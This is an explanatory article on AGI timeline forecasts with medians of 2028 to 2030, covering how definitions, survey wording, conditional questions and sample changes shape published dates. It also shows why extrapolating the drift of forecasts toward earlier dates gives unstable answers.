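# AGI forecasts of 2028 to 2030, and what falling predictions and extrapolated trends can show

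## What does a median AGI date of 2028 to 2030 mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of its arrival, known in the field as timelines, come from surveys of researchers, online forecasting platforms, AI companies and small groups that build mathematical models of AI progress. During 2026, many forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2028 and 2030, while the large expert surveys still put that date around the middle of the century. Each forecaster uses a particular definition of AGI, and each quoted year summarises a range of possible arrival dates and their probabilities. Newspaper reports of "AGI by 2029" usually omit both the definition and the probabilities.

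### One point on a distribution

A full timeline is a probability distribution that divides 100% among the years in which AGI might arrive and the possibility that it never does. The median is the date by which half of that probability has accumulated, and it doesn't specify how the other half is spread. In an example with invented figures, two forecasters, Ada and Ben, each estimate at the start of 2027 the chance that AGI will exist by the end of certain years.

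| AGI exists by the end of | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 14% | 14% |
| 2028 | 34% | 34% |
| 2029 | 50% | 50% |
| 2035 | 75% | 57% |
| 2050 | 90% | 65% |
| Later than 2050, or never | 10% | 35% |

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ada and Ben, both give 2029 as their median date for AGI. Ada believes that if AGI misses that date, it will probably be a few years late. Ben believes that AGI either comes soon or needs something that present methods lack. If 2029 ends without AGI and they learn nothing else, each removes the half of the probability assigned to dates through 2029 and doubles the rest. Ada's new median is 2035, with a 20% chance of a date after 2050. Ben's new median is after 2050, because he now gives those dates a 70% chance. The original forecasts are nearly opposite for a pension fund, which must plan decades ahead, even though they are interchangeable for a decision whose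 results arrive by 2029.

Real forecasts also have long right-hand tails. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. A crowd's forecast can have a long tail too. In a February 2025 snapshot of the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median was 2030, the middle half of the probability ran from 2026 to 2038, and 1.7% lay after 2199.

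The same forecasts can be expressed as yearly hazards. The hazard for a year is the chance that AGI arrives in that year if it has not arrived before. Ada and Ben each give a 14% probability to AGI arriving before 2028 and 20% to it arriving in 2028, so their hazard for 2028 is 20/86, or about 23%. Over the 21 years from 2030 to 2050, Ada's probability that AGI has not yet arrived falls from 50% to 10%, so her average hazard is 1 − (10/50)^(1/21), or about 7.4% a year. Ben's average over the same period is about 1.7% a year.

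The result is very different if the hazard is constant. To reach even odds in three years, it must satisfy (1 − h)³ = 0.5, which gives h ≈ 20.6%. At that rate, the chance of having no AGI by the end of 2050 is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. Anyone who combines a 2029 median with a substantial probability of AGI arriving after 2050 must therefore expect the hazard to fall after 2029, and should explain why. Money or computing power might run short, or the failure to reach AGI by then might itself be evidence that something is missing.

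Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check the calibration of an AGI forecast alone, and people look instead at the forecaster's record on other questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, credits the Metaculus crowd with strong calibration on closed questions, but adds that this does not guarantee accuracy on an unprecedented event.

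Checking any forecast also requires resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether the event has happened. For the question "Will an AI pass a bar exam by 2028?", the criteria must specify which exam, what pass mark, who grades it and whether the AI may search the web.

### Medians, most likely years and scenarios

In the table above, the most likely single year is 2028, with 20% of the probability, but the median falls at the end of 2029. The most likely year (the mode) tends to come before the median when a distribution has a long right tail. Even the most likely year can have a low probability. Ada and Ben each think there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives in another year or never.

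Confusion between the two has already distorted press coverage. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a narrative in which AI overtakes humans during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, had a median AGI date of 2027 when drafting began in January 2024. By publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers, including The Guardian, for comparing its old most likely year with newer figures of another kind. Some of those figures came from running the group's model with every parameter at its median value, which can give a different date from the median of many simulated runs. Between the publication of *AI 2027* and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later, to December 2030. Counting from 2027, the year in the title,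 adds a year to the delay.

A published scenario describes one detailed course of events that its writers consider plausible. Adding details makes the scenario less likely to happen exactly as described. If it has ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of happening as described, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. People can write a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 even if they think that date is unlikely, and an error in one episode is weak evidence against their median.

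Dated predictions by companies are even harder to compare with median forecasts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises the question of what probability Anthropic assigns to this, since only some of its statements, such as "we expect", sound like more than 50%. Without that probability, the date cannot be listed as a median.

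### The events behind the dates

At one point in 2026, Metaculus showed median forecasts of September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. The dates are about three years apart because the two questions set different conditions for what counts.

The Metaculus question for the weaker target originally had a stronger title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Its early text requires a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person finds easy. It must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, a text-only contest. It must score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance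 exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data. It must explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The system must also be integrated enough to, say, explain its reasoning on an exam question, so a bundle of specialised programs does not qualify.

The harder question also has four conditions, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a prediction market, reproduces in full:

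- a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges deliberately try to unmask the machine;
- the assembly of a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable robotic hardware;
- 90% average accuracy on a large set of exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each subject;
- 90% of interview-level programming problems solved at the first attempt.

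By February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, this wording no longer included the 75% minimum for each subject and kept only the required average.

Both lists have the merit of using tests that someone can run. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds the harder list both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because robotics lags behind other AI work, so AI could do most remote jobs long before it passes the model car test. It is also too loose because none of its tests requires long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do those jobs.

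Surveys of experts use broader targets. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, rather than when it will exist.

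The AI Futures Project divides progress toward AGI into stages. An Automated Coder (AC) can replace an AI company's whole coding staff, meaning the company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) does the same for the research staff, including their judgement about which experiments are worth running. Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and comes closest to what most people mean by AGI. Even one person's forecast depends on the stage. Lifland's median was mid-2032 for AC and the start of 2035 for TED-AI.

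The table lists these definitions alongside high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour, the two definitions from the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers.

| Target | What the AI must match or beat | Physical work included | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Typical graduate, on four tests | No | None |
| First general AI | Some humans, on four tests | Yes, one assembly job | None |
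| HLMI | Human workers, at every task | Yes, by its wording | Cheaper than humans |
| Full automation of labour | Human workers, in every occupation | Yes | Cheaper than humans |
| AGI in LEAP | 90th-percentile professionals | No | Five times human cost |
| AC | An AI company's coding staff | No | None stated |
| SAR | The best human AI researchers | No | None stated |
| TED-AI | Top experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | None stated |

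All eight concern what AI can do. Other forecasts concern how it is used or what effects it has. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. They note that productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, though software spreads much faster than factory wiring did.

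### Seventy years from a change of wording

The best evidence that a question's wording changes the forecast date comes from the largest of the AI Impacts surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in the autumn of 2023. One group forecast when HLMI would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The date given a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

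An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so on a plain reading the two events should nearly coincide. Yet a gap of more than sixty years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they offer several possible explanations. The second group had first considered particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made automating every occupation seem harder. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" and desk work when they read "tasks". Or they might have forecast adoption despite the instruction, which is an easy mistake to make, since Sarma and colleagues themselves describe full automation of labour as a target that requires economic deployment.

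The forecast also depends on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents named the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Answers from the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those from the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves with equal weight for the two formats, so 2047 is a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057. Adamczewski (2024) shows in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve further judgement calls.

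A ten-year difference between two surveys may therefore reflect differences in the questionnaires as much as in the respondents' beliefs. But definitions do not explain all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different timelines.

### Forecasts with an "if"

Many published dates are conditional. Researchers answering the HLMI question were instructed to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so they were supposed to ignore risks such as a world war. The occupations question did not include this instruction, which may also contribute to the gap.

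Another common condition is that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI by 2030 has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 25% chance. The overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Her overall median is therefore 2030, but her median assuming no slowdown is earlier, and she can truthfully quote either.

The LEAP figures show how large this effect can be. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. News reports tend to give the 2050 date without the condition. Multiplying these chances by 0.8 gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because it combines the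 medians of two separate answers, but it moves the date by more than the span from 2028 to 2030.

### Two arguments for an early date

People who defend a median of 2028 to 2030 tend to combine two arguments. The first is that forecasters have kept moving their dates earlier, a pattern known as drift, so the current dates are probably still too late. This assumes that past revisions are a guide to the next ones, and that the revisions are real, meaning that the earlier and later forecasts give the same statistic for the same definition of AGI. The second is that measured AI capabilities, such as the length of software task that a model can complete, have grown at a fairly regular rate, and a few more years of the same growth would bring them to levels that resemble AGI. This doesn't depend on forecasters' revisions, but it does assume that the growth will continue and that the measurements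 track what the definitions describe. Forecasters revise their dates partly because they watch the same trends, so anyone who treats drift as separate support counts some of the evidence twice.

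## What dates do forecasters give, and how have they moved?

In early December 2026, published dates for a 50% chance of AGI, or something close to it, ranged from 2027 to 2050. Since the summer, the Metaculus median had moved from 2033 into the 2028–2030 range, while some of the best-known individual forecasters had moved from that range to 2027. Dates from the large expert surveys were still between 2042 and 2050, but respondents had answered in the spring of 2026 or earlier.

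### The latest dates

On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median for the first "general" AI system was 8 November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and another quarter after October 2036. The median for a "weakly general" system, which is easier to achieve, was 3 September 2027. A quarter of the probability for that system lay before 23 September 2026, which had already passed, so some forecasters apparently believe that an existing system will turn out to qualify. Both medians had been later on 20 June, at February 2033 for the general system and June 2028 for the weakly general one.

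The AI Futures Project revised its dates two weeks after the October reading. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their forecasts of the chance that TED-AI, the stage closest to AGI, would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. A forecaster at 65% has a median no later than 2027, but one at 35% has a median of 2028 or later, so some of the group may still have AGI medians between 2028 and 2030.

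Their main reason was a November report by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in that report, and describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small community whose premises others strongly contest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter thezvi, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028, which implies a median in 2028.

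Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, kept the same date for almost fifteen years. In late 2011 he gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028, and he repeated the forecast in 2023, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. He has since applied the forecast to "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. That puts full AGI in the early 2030s. Legg was still "comfortable" with his 50% in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reported that he had raised it to 65% by the end of November.

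The heads of AI companies give dates without probabilities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AGI could be two to three years away, down from the five to ten years he gave in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* puts the newer estimate at 2028 or 2029. Hassabis also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology more seriously, which is a reason not to read his dates as plain forecasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic repeated in January 2026 that he expected "Nobel laureate-level" AI by 2026 or 2027, according to a small newsletter, *AGI Forecasting*. The nearest equivalent for Sam Altman of OpenAI is an October 2025 TechCrunch headline, displayed beside the AGI question on Metaculus, about a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. That is closer to SAR than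 to AGI, and it describes his own company's plans.

Surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its LEAP panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median year for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other forecasting questions. Both medians are conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100. AI Impacts published its newest survey of AI researchers in September 2026, with an even-odds date of 2042. It collected the answers in December 2024, so they predate nearly two years of new models.

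Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a particular interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030 on the harder Metaculus definition. 80,000 Hours dates that forecast to 2023. A play-money market on Manifold uses the same definition and showed 2036 in April 2026. That date is an average, and a long tail of late dates makes it later than the median. If a forecaster gave a 60% chance to 2030 and 40% to 2046, the average would be 2036 and the median 2030. The market was also thinly traded, so it deserves little weight.

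| Forecaster | Target | Date or probability | Made | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | October 2026 | None |
| Metaculus crowd | First general AI | November 2030 | October 2026 | None |
| AI Futures forecasters | SAR | Probably in 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures forecasters | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
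| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Late 2026 | No slowdown |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% by 2028 | November 2026 | None stated |
| Hassabis | AGI, not defined | 2028 or 2029, no probability | October 2026 | None stated |
| Amodei | "Nobel laureate-level" AI | 2026 or 2027, no probability | January 2026 | None stated |
| Altman | "Legitimate AI researcher" | By 2028, no probability | October 2025 | None stated |
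| AI Impacts respondents | HLMI | 2042 | December 2024 | No major disruption to science |
| LEAP superforecasters | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047 | Spring 2026 | It happens before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | Spring 2026 | It happens before 2100 |
| Samotsvety | First general AI | About 28% by 2030 | 2023 | None stated |
| Manifold market | First general AI | 2036, an average | April 2026 | None |

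Metaculus is the only large group here with a median between 2028 and 2030, near the end of that range. The expert surveys have never had a median in it. Mowshowitz implies a date in the range for SAR, and Hassabis names years inside it. Kokotajlo's SAR forecast was in the range until the autumn. In August he gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland moved his SAR median from about 2030 to 2027. Legg's 65% now puts his median for minimal AGI before 2028, the date he had kept since 2011.

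### Eight years of AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The 2016 survey, published in 2018, gave 2061, according to Longterm Wiki. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later, a 13-year drop that 80,000 Hours attributes to surprise at ChatGPT and the language models behind it. The December 2024 survey gave 2042.

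Over the whole period the date moved 19 years earlier, or about 2.3 years per calendar year, but no single interval was close to that average. Researchers moved the date by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in about one year, then by five years in a little over one. Extending the trend from the first two surveys would have given a date of about 2060 for the 2023 survey, and extending the fall from 2022 to 2023 would have given 2034 for 2024. The date moved earlier each time, but the rate varied widely, and there are only four surveys.

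### Metaculus and two individual records

According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus forecast for general AI fell from fifty years away in 2020 to about five years away in 2024. People often quote the change this way, which slightly overstates it, because even an unrevised date gets one year closer each year. The predicted date moved about forty years earlier, from about 2070 to about 2030.

The next table compares that record with Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median AGI forecasts. The AI Futures Project has reconstructed Kokotajlo's back to 2018 and Lifland's back to 2021. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their TED-AI dates a year and a half earlier, so the table's entries for April 2026 subtract the same amount.

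| When the forecast was made | Metaculus, general AI | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 2070 | – |
| 2020 | About 2070 | 2050, then 2030 | – |
| 2021 | – | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | – | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | – | 2027 | 2038 |
| February to April 2025 | April 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | July 2032 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| October to November 2025 | June 2033 | 2030 | 2035 |
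| January to February 2026 | 2033 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April to June 2026 | February 2033 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| October to November 2026 | November 2030 | 35–65% before 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 |

Most of the fall in Kokotajlo's median came before ChatGPT appeared. It dropped by 40 years between 2018 and November 2020, then by only three more over the next four years. Lifland's fell later and more gradually. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI safety. The two forecasters' medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by April 2025, almost entirely because Lifland's fell.

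The median forecast on Metaculus shifted later by more than three years between early 2025 and October 2025, then earlier by about two and a half years by October 2026. The net change was only seven months later, so comparing just the first and last readings would miss most of the movement.

The weakly general question shows the same reversal. Its median was once January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. In July 2025 the median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was May 2027. Over the next eleven months it moved 13 months later, to June 2028. By October 2026 it had moved earlier, to September 2027, which was still four months later than in July 2025.

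### The reversal of 2025

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts fifteen forecasters who have published at least two dated forecasts with some indication of uncertainty. They include Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Hassabis, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, METR's Ajeya Cotra, the Metaculus crowd and FutureSearch itself. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier, though some, such as Tamay Besiroglu, did not. During 2025, many moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

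Some forecasters changed their dates in 2025 in response to the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, explains that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, under which models might by August have been completing half of the software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but there was no very large jump, even though companies had scaled up their training considerably. Kokotajlo gave a similar reason for changing his forecast in February 2025. He suspected that a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had shaped his intuitions.

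Other revisions came from corrected calculations. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 partly because he and his colleagues had fixed errors in their model. The AI Futures Project's replacement model, published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point, which did not depend on any AI system performing worse than expected.

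In 2026, forecasts moved back to earlier dates after faster progress in coding. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved his median for the Automated Coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They wrote that progress on long coding tasks had exceeded their expectations over the previous three to five months. The larger revision came in November.

FutureSearch's chart has weaknesses that its author acknowledges. It applies one definition of AGI to every forecast, that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and this fits some forecasts only loosely. It also rounds the forecasts to four dates, so a revision from January 2026 can appear under late 2025. People also choose when to publish a revision. Those whose views have not changed rarely write a post saying so, and a chart of "everyone who revised" omits them.

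The fifteen lines aren't fifteen independent opinions either. Kokotajlo attributed his February 2025 move mainly to an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, another forecaster on the chart, had been developing. He settled on the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, who is also on the chart. Lifland's explanation for moving from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 includes "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". When such forecasters revise their dates together, they may be responding separately to the same evidence or persuading one another, and the chart looks the same either way.

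### Changes in who answers

Following the same people over time separates changes of opinion from changes in who answers. In an invented example, five forecasters have median dates of 2030, 2034, 2040, 2050 and 2060, so the middle date is 2040. Four newcomers join with 2028, 2029, 2031 and 2032. The middle date of the nine is now 2032, eight years earlier, though nobody has changed their mind. It would still be 2032 if each of the original five had made their date two years later. A newspaper could then report that the forecast had fallen by eight years, even though everyone who answered twice had chosen a later date.

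Something similar may have happened on Metaculus in the spring of 2022. The median date for weakly general AI dropped six years, to 2036, and the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in about a month. Existing forecasters may have revised their dates, or new forecasters may have entered earlier ones, but the published median does not show which happened.

Newcomers are a much less likely explanation for the drop in 2026. The general AI question on Metaculus had about 1,900 forecasters in both June and October. Allowing for rounding, fewer than a hundred people can have joined, around 5% of the crowd. That is too few to account for most of a shift of more than two years, so existing members must have done most of the revising. It is unknown how many of them revised their forecasts, since some of the 1,900 may not have looked at their answers for years.

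AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published, so each survey draws on a partly different population. The 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023 therefore combines changes of mind with changes in who was publishing on AI. 80,000 Hours reports that the expected date for AI to write simple Python code moved from around 2027 in the 2022 survey to 2025 in the 2023 survey, and that most other task dates also became earlier. Because answers to so many questions shifted, the fall is unlikely to be a fluke of how the HLMI question was worded, but a change in respondents could also explain the shift.

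A panel can show whether individuals have changed their forecasts, because it questions the same people more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute matches LEAP members' answers across waves. On how important a technology AI will become, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. An average would have hidden most of this movement, because the increases and decreases largely offset each other. The share of matched experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%, and newcomers cannot explain this increase because the same experts answered both times.

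### Changes in the question

Tracking individuals does not remove the problem of definitions, because people change what they are forecasting. Kokotajlo's 2070 date is estimated from a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040, and his 2050 date from a 40% chance by the same year. In November 2020, he gave even odds that a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, would arrive by 2030. In November 2023, he was forecasting when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did remotely. His steepest fall, from 2050 to 2030 within one year, coincides with one of these changes of target, so its size is uncertain. A change of target could also hide movement in Legg's forecast, which stayed at 2028. His target was "human-level" AI in 2011 and "minimal AGI" later, and if minimal AGI is the easier target, his forecast for the harder one moved later.

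Metaculus also made its target slightly easier when it removed the 75% minimum for each exam subject. The median was still 2033 in June, months after that edit, so the edit probably contributed little to the median's later decline.

Combining readings from different questions is a more serious error. In a summary last updated in January 2026, Longterm Wiki gives a Metaculus median of November 2027 and also reports a fall from fifty years to five since 2020. The November 2027 date fits the weakly general question, but the fifty-year figure comes from the general question, whose median was 2033 at the time of the update. Treating the two as one series overstates the drop by more than five years. The same mistake is easy to make with prediction markets. *Forecasting AGI* describes Manifold markets on whether AI can perform any intellectual task that a human can, and suggests that this looser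 wording may explain why their dates differ from those on Metaculus.

Lifland's median date for SAR moved from about 2030 at the start of 2026 to 2027 in the November revisions. The change is easy to misread as eight years, because his median at the start of the year for TED-AI, a later stage, was January 2035.

A forecaster's stated median is an imprecise measure of their opinion, even when the definition stays the same. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecaster who had published dates before placed his TED-AI median between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, and probably closer to Lifland's. After rechecking his numbers, he corrected himself and said he was close to Lifland on both AC and TED-AI, with a slightly later date for TED-AI. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Nothing had happened in AI between the two answers, so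 a change of a few months in anyone's median may not reflect any news.

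## Does the drift towards earlier dates imply a still earlier one?

The argument from drift is that forecasters seem to habitually underestimate AI progress. AI researchers, the Metaculus crowd, Kokotajlo and Lifland have all moved their dates earlier by about two decades or more. If their errors had been random, some of the very large revisions should have been towards later dates, but the postponements of 2025 were a few years at most. Nobody has shown that forecasters have corrected this habit, so even an outsider with no technical knowledge could conclude that AGI will probably arrive before the published dates, just as a client whose builder has postponed the completion date three times has good reason to expect a fourth delay.

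Some people go further and extend the drift until it produces a date of its own.

### Where a falling forecast meets the calendar

Suppose that at time t the forecast date is F, and that forecasters move it m years earlier in each calendar year. After s more years the forecast date is F − ms, and the calendar has reached t + s. The two are equal when s = (F − t)/(1 + m), so they meet at

t + (F − t)/(1 + m).

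A forecast made at the start of 2027 might predict AGI in 2037. If the forecast never changes, the current date reaches the predicted one in 2037. If it moves one year earlier each year, this happens in 2032, and if it moves four years earlier each year, in 2029. If it moves half a year later each year, this happens only in 2047, and if it moves a full year later each year, it never happens.

In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Chris_Leong (2023) pointed out on the online forum LessWrong how close the Metaculus dates had come. One commenter, Gabe M, fitted a straight line to the history of the harder Metaculus question. The predicted date had moved earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year, and if that trend continued, it would match the current date on 9 October 2025. An earlier download of the same data had given a rate of 6.5 years per year and a date in June 2025.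 When Gabe M used only the forecasts made from 2022 onwards, the rate rose to 16 years per year and the date moved to 31 October 2023.

Other commenters saw the problem at once. One noted that the graph was shaped like an upside-down V, because the dates had drifted later throughout 2021 before dropping steeply. Another suggested that forecasters had made one big revision in early 2022 and changed little since. If so, m was close to zero, and the best extrapolation was the current forecast, about ten years away. The same graph could therefore support a date in 2023, 2025 or the early 2030s.

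The line that ended in October 2025 matched the forecasts quite well for a while. By early 2025 it had fallen to about 2029, when the actual Metaculus median was April 2030. To stay on the line, the median would have had to fall to the present day over the following months. Forecasters instead moved it later, and by October it was June 2033.

Repeating the extrapolation on current Metaculus data gives equally unstable answers. Between June and October 2026, the median forecast for general AI fell from February 2033 to November 2030, a rate of more than six years per year. If that rate continued, the forecast date would meet the current date in spring 2027. Since early 2025, however, the median has moved slightly later overall, and extrapolating from that longer period would have the two dates meet in about 2033.

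### Six answers from four surveys

The AI Impacts surveys offer a cleaner series, since their main question has hardly changed. Their dates for HLMI were 2061, 2060, 2047 and 2042. The second survey ran from June to August 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Researchers answered the third in October 2023, which AI Impacts counts as fourteen months later, and the fourth in December 2024. The table below applies the formula to every pair of surveys, with the first assumed to have taken place in mid-2016 and each extrapolation starting from the later survey of the pair.

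| Surveys compared | Fall per calendar year | Date at which forecast and calendar meet |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2022 | 0.2 years | 2055 |
| 2016 and 2023 | 1.9 years | Late 2031 |
| 2016 and 2024 | 2.3 years | Early 2030 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 11.1 years | Late 2025 |
| 2022 and 2024 | 7.7 years | Late 2026 |
| 2023 and 2024 | 4.3 years | Early 2028 |

The answers span almost thirty years. Someone could quote the two that fall between 2028 and 2030 as support for that range, but the method gives no reason to prefer those pairs over the others. One answer, late 2025, has already proved wrong because HLMI did not arrive by then.

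Small differences in the inputs matter too. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business news article about the newest survey, gives the 2022 date as 2059 rather than 2060. Using 2059 changes the first answer in the table from 2055 to 2050.

The steepest fall also coincides with a change in the sample. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers invited authors from two publication venues until 2022 and from six in 2023 and 2024, so the 2023 and 2024 surveys are the most alike. Even there, Portfolio reports a response rate of 10% and a probable shortage of researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues. Sarma and colleagues point to a possible bias in the opposite direction, since such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field.

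When the fall is steep, the formula divides by a large 1 + m, so its result depends mostly on how quickly people have been changing their minds and very little on the date they forecast. Respondents to the 2024 survey put the full automation of all occupations in 2098. The 2023 survey's date was 2116, so the forecast fell by 18 years in fourteen months. Extending that fall gives a meeting in mid-2029, little more than a year after the one for HLMI, even though respondents put the two events 56 years apart.

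### Why a probability should have no expected drift

The formula assumes that forecasters will keep revising their forecasts predictably. If they can predict a revision themselves, they should make it now.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster, Clara, thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. She expects the coming year to bring strong results with 60% probability and weak results with 40%. She would raise her forecast to 65% after strong results and lower it to 27.5% after weak ones. Her average future forecast is 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 50%, the same as her present one. If she would instead say 40% after weak results, the average would be 55%, so her present 50% would be too low by her own reckoning, and she could correct it without waiting for the results.

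This follows from the rules of probability, under which the chance of an event equals the average of its chances given each possible piece of evidence, weighted by how likely that evidence is. Mathematicians use the term martingale for a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value, and writers on rationality call the rule for beliefs the conservation of expected evidence. It applies to anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and it concerns that person's own expectations.

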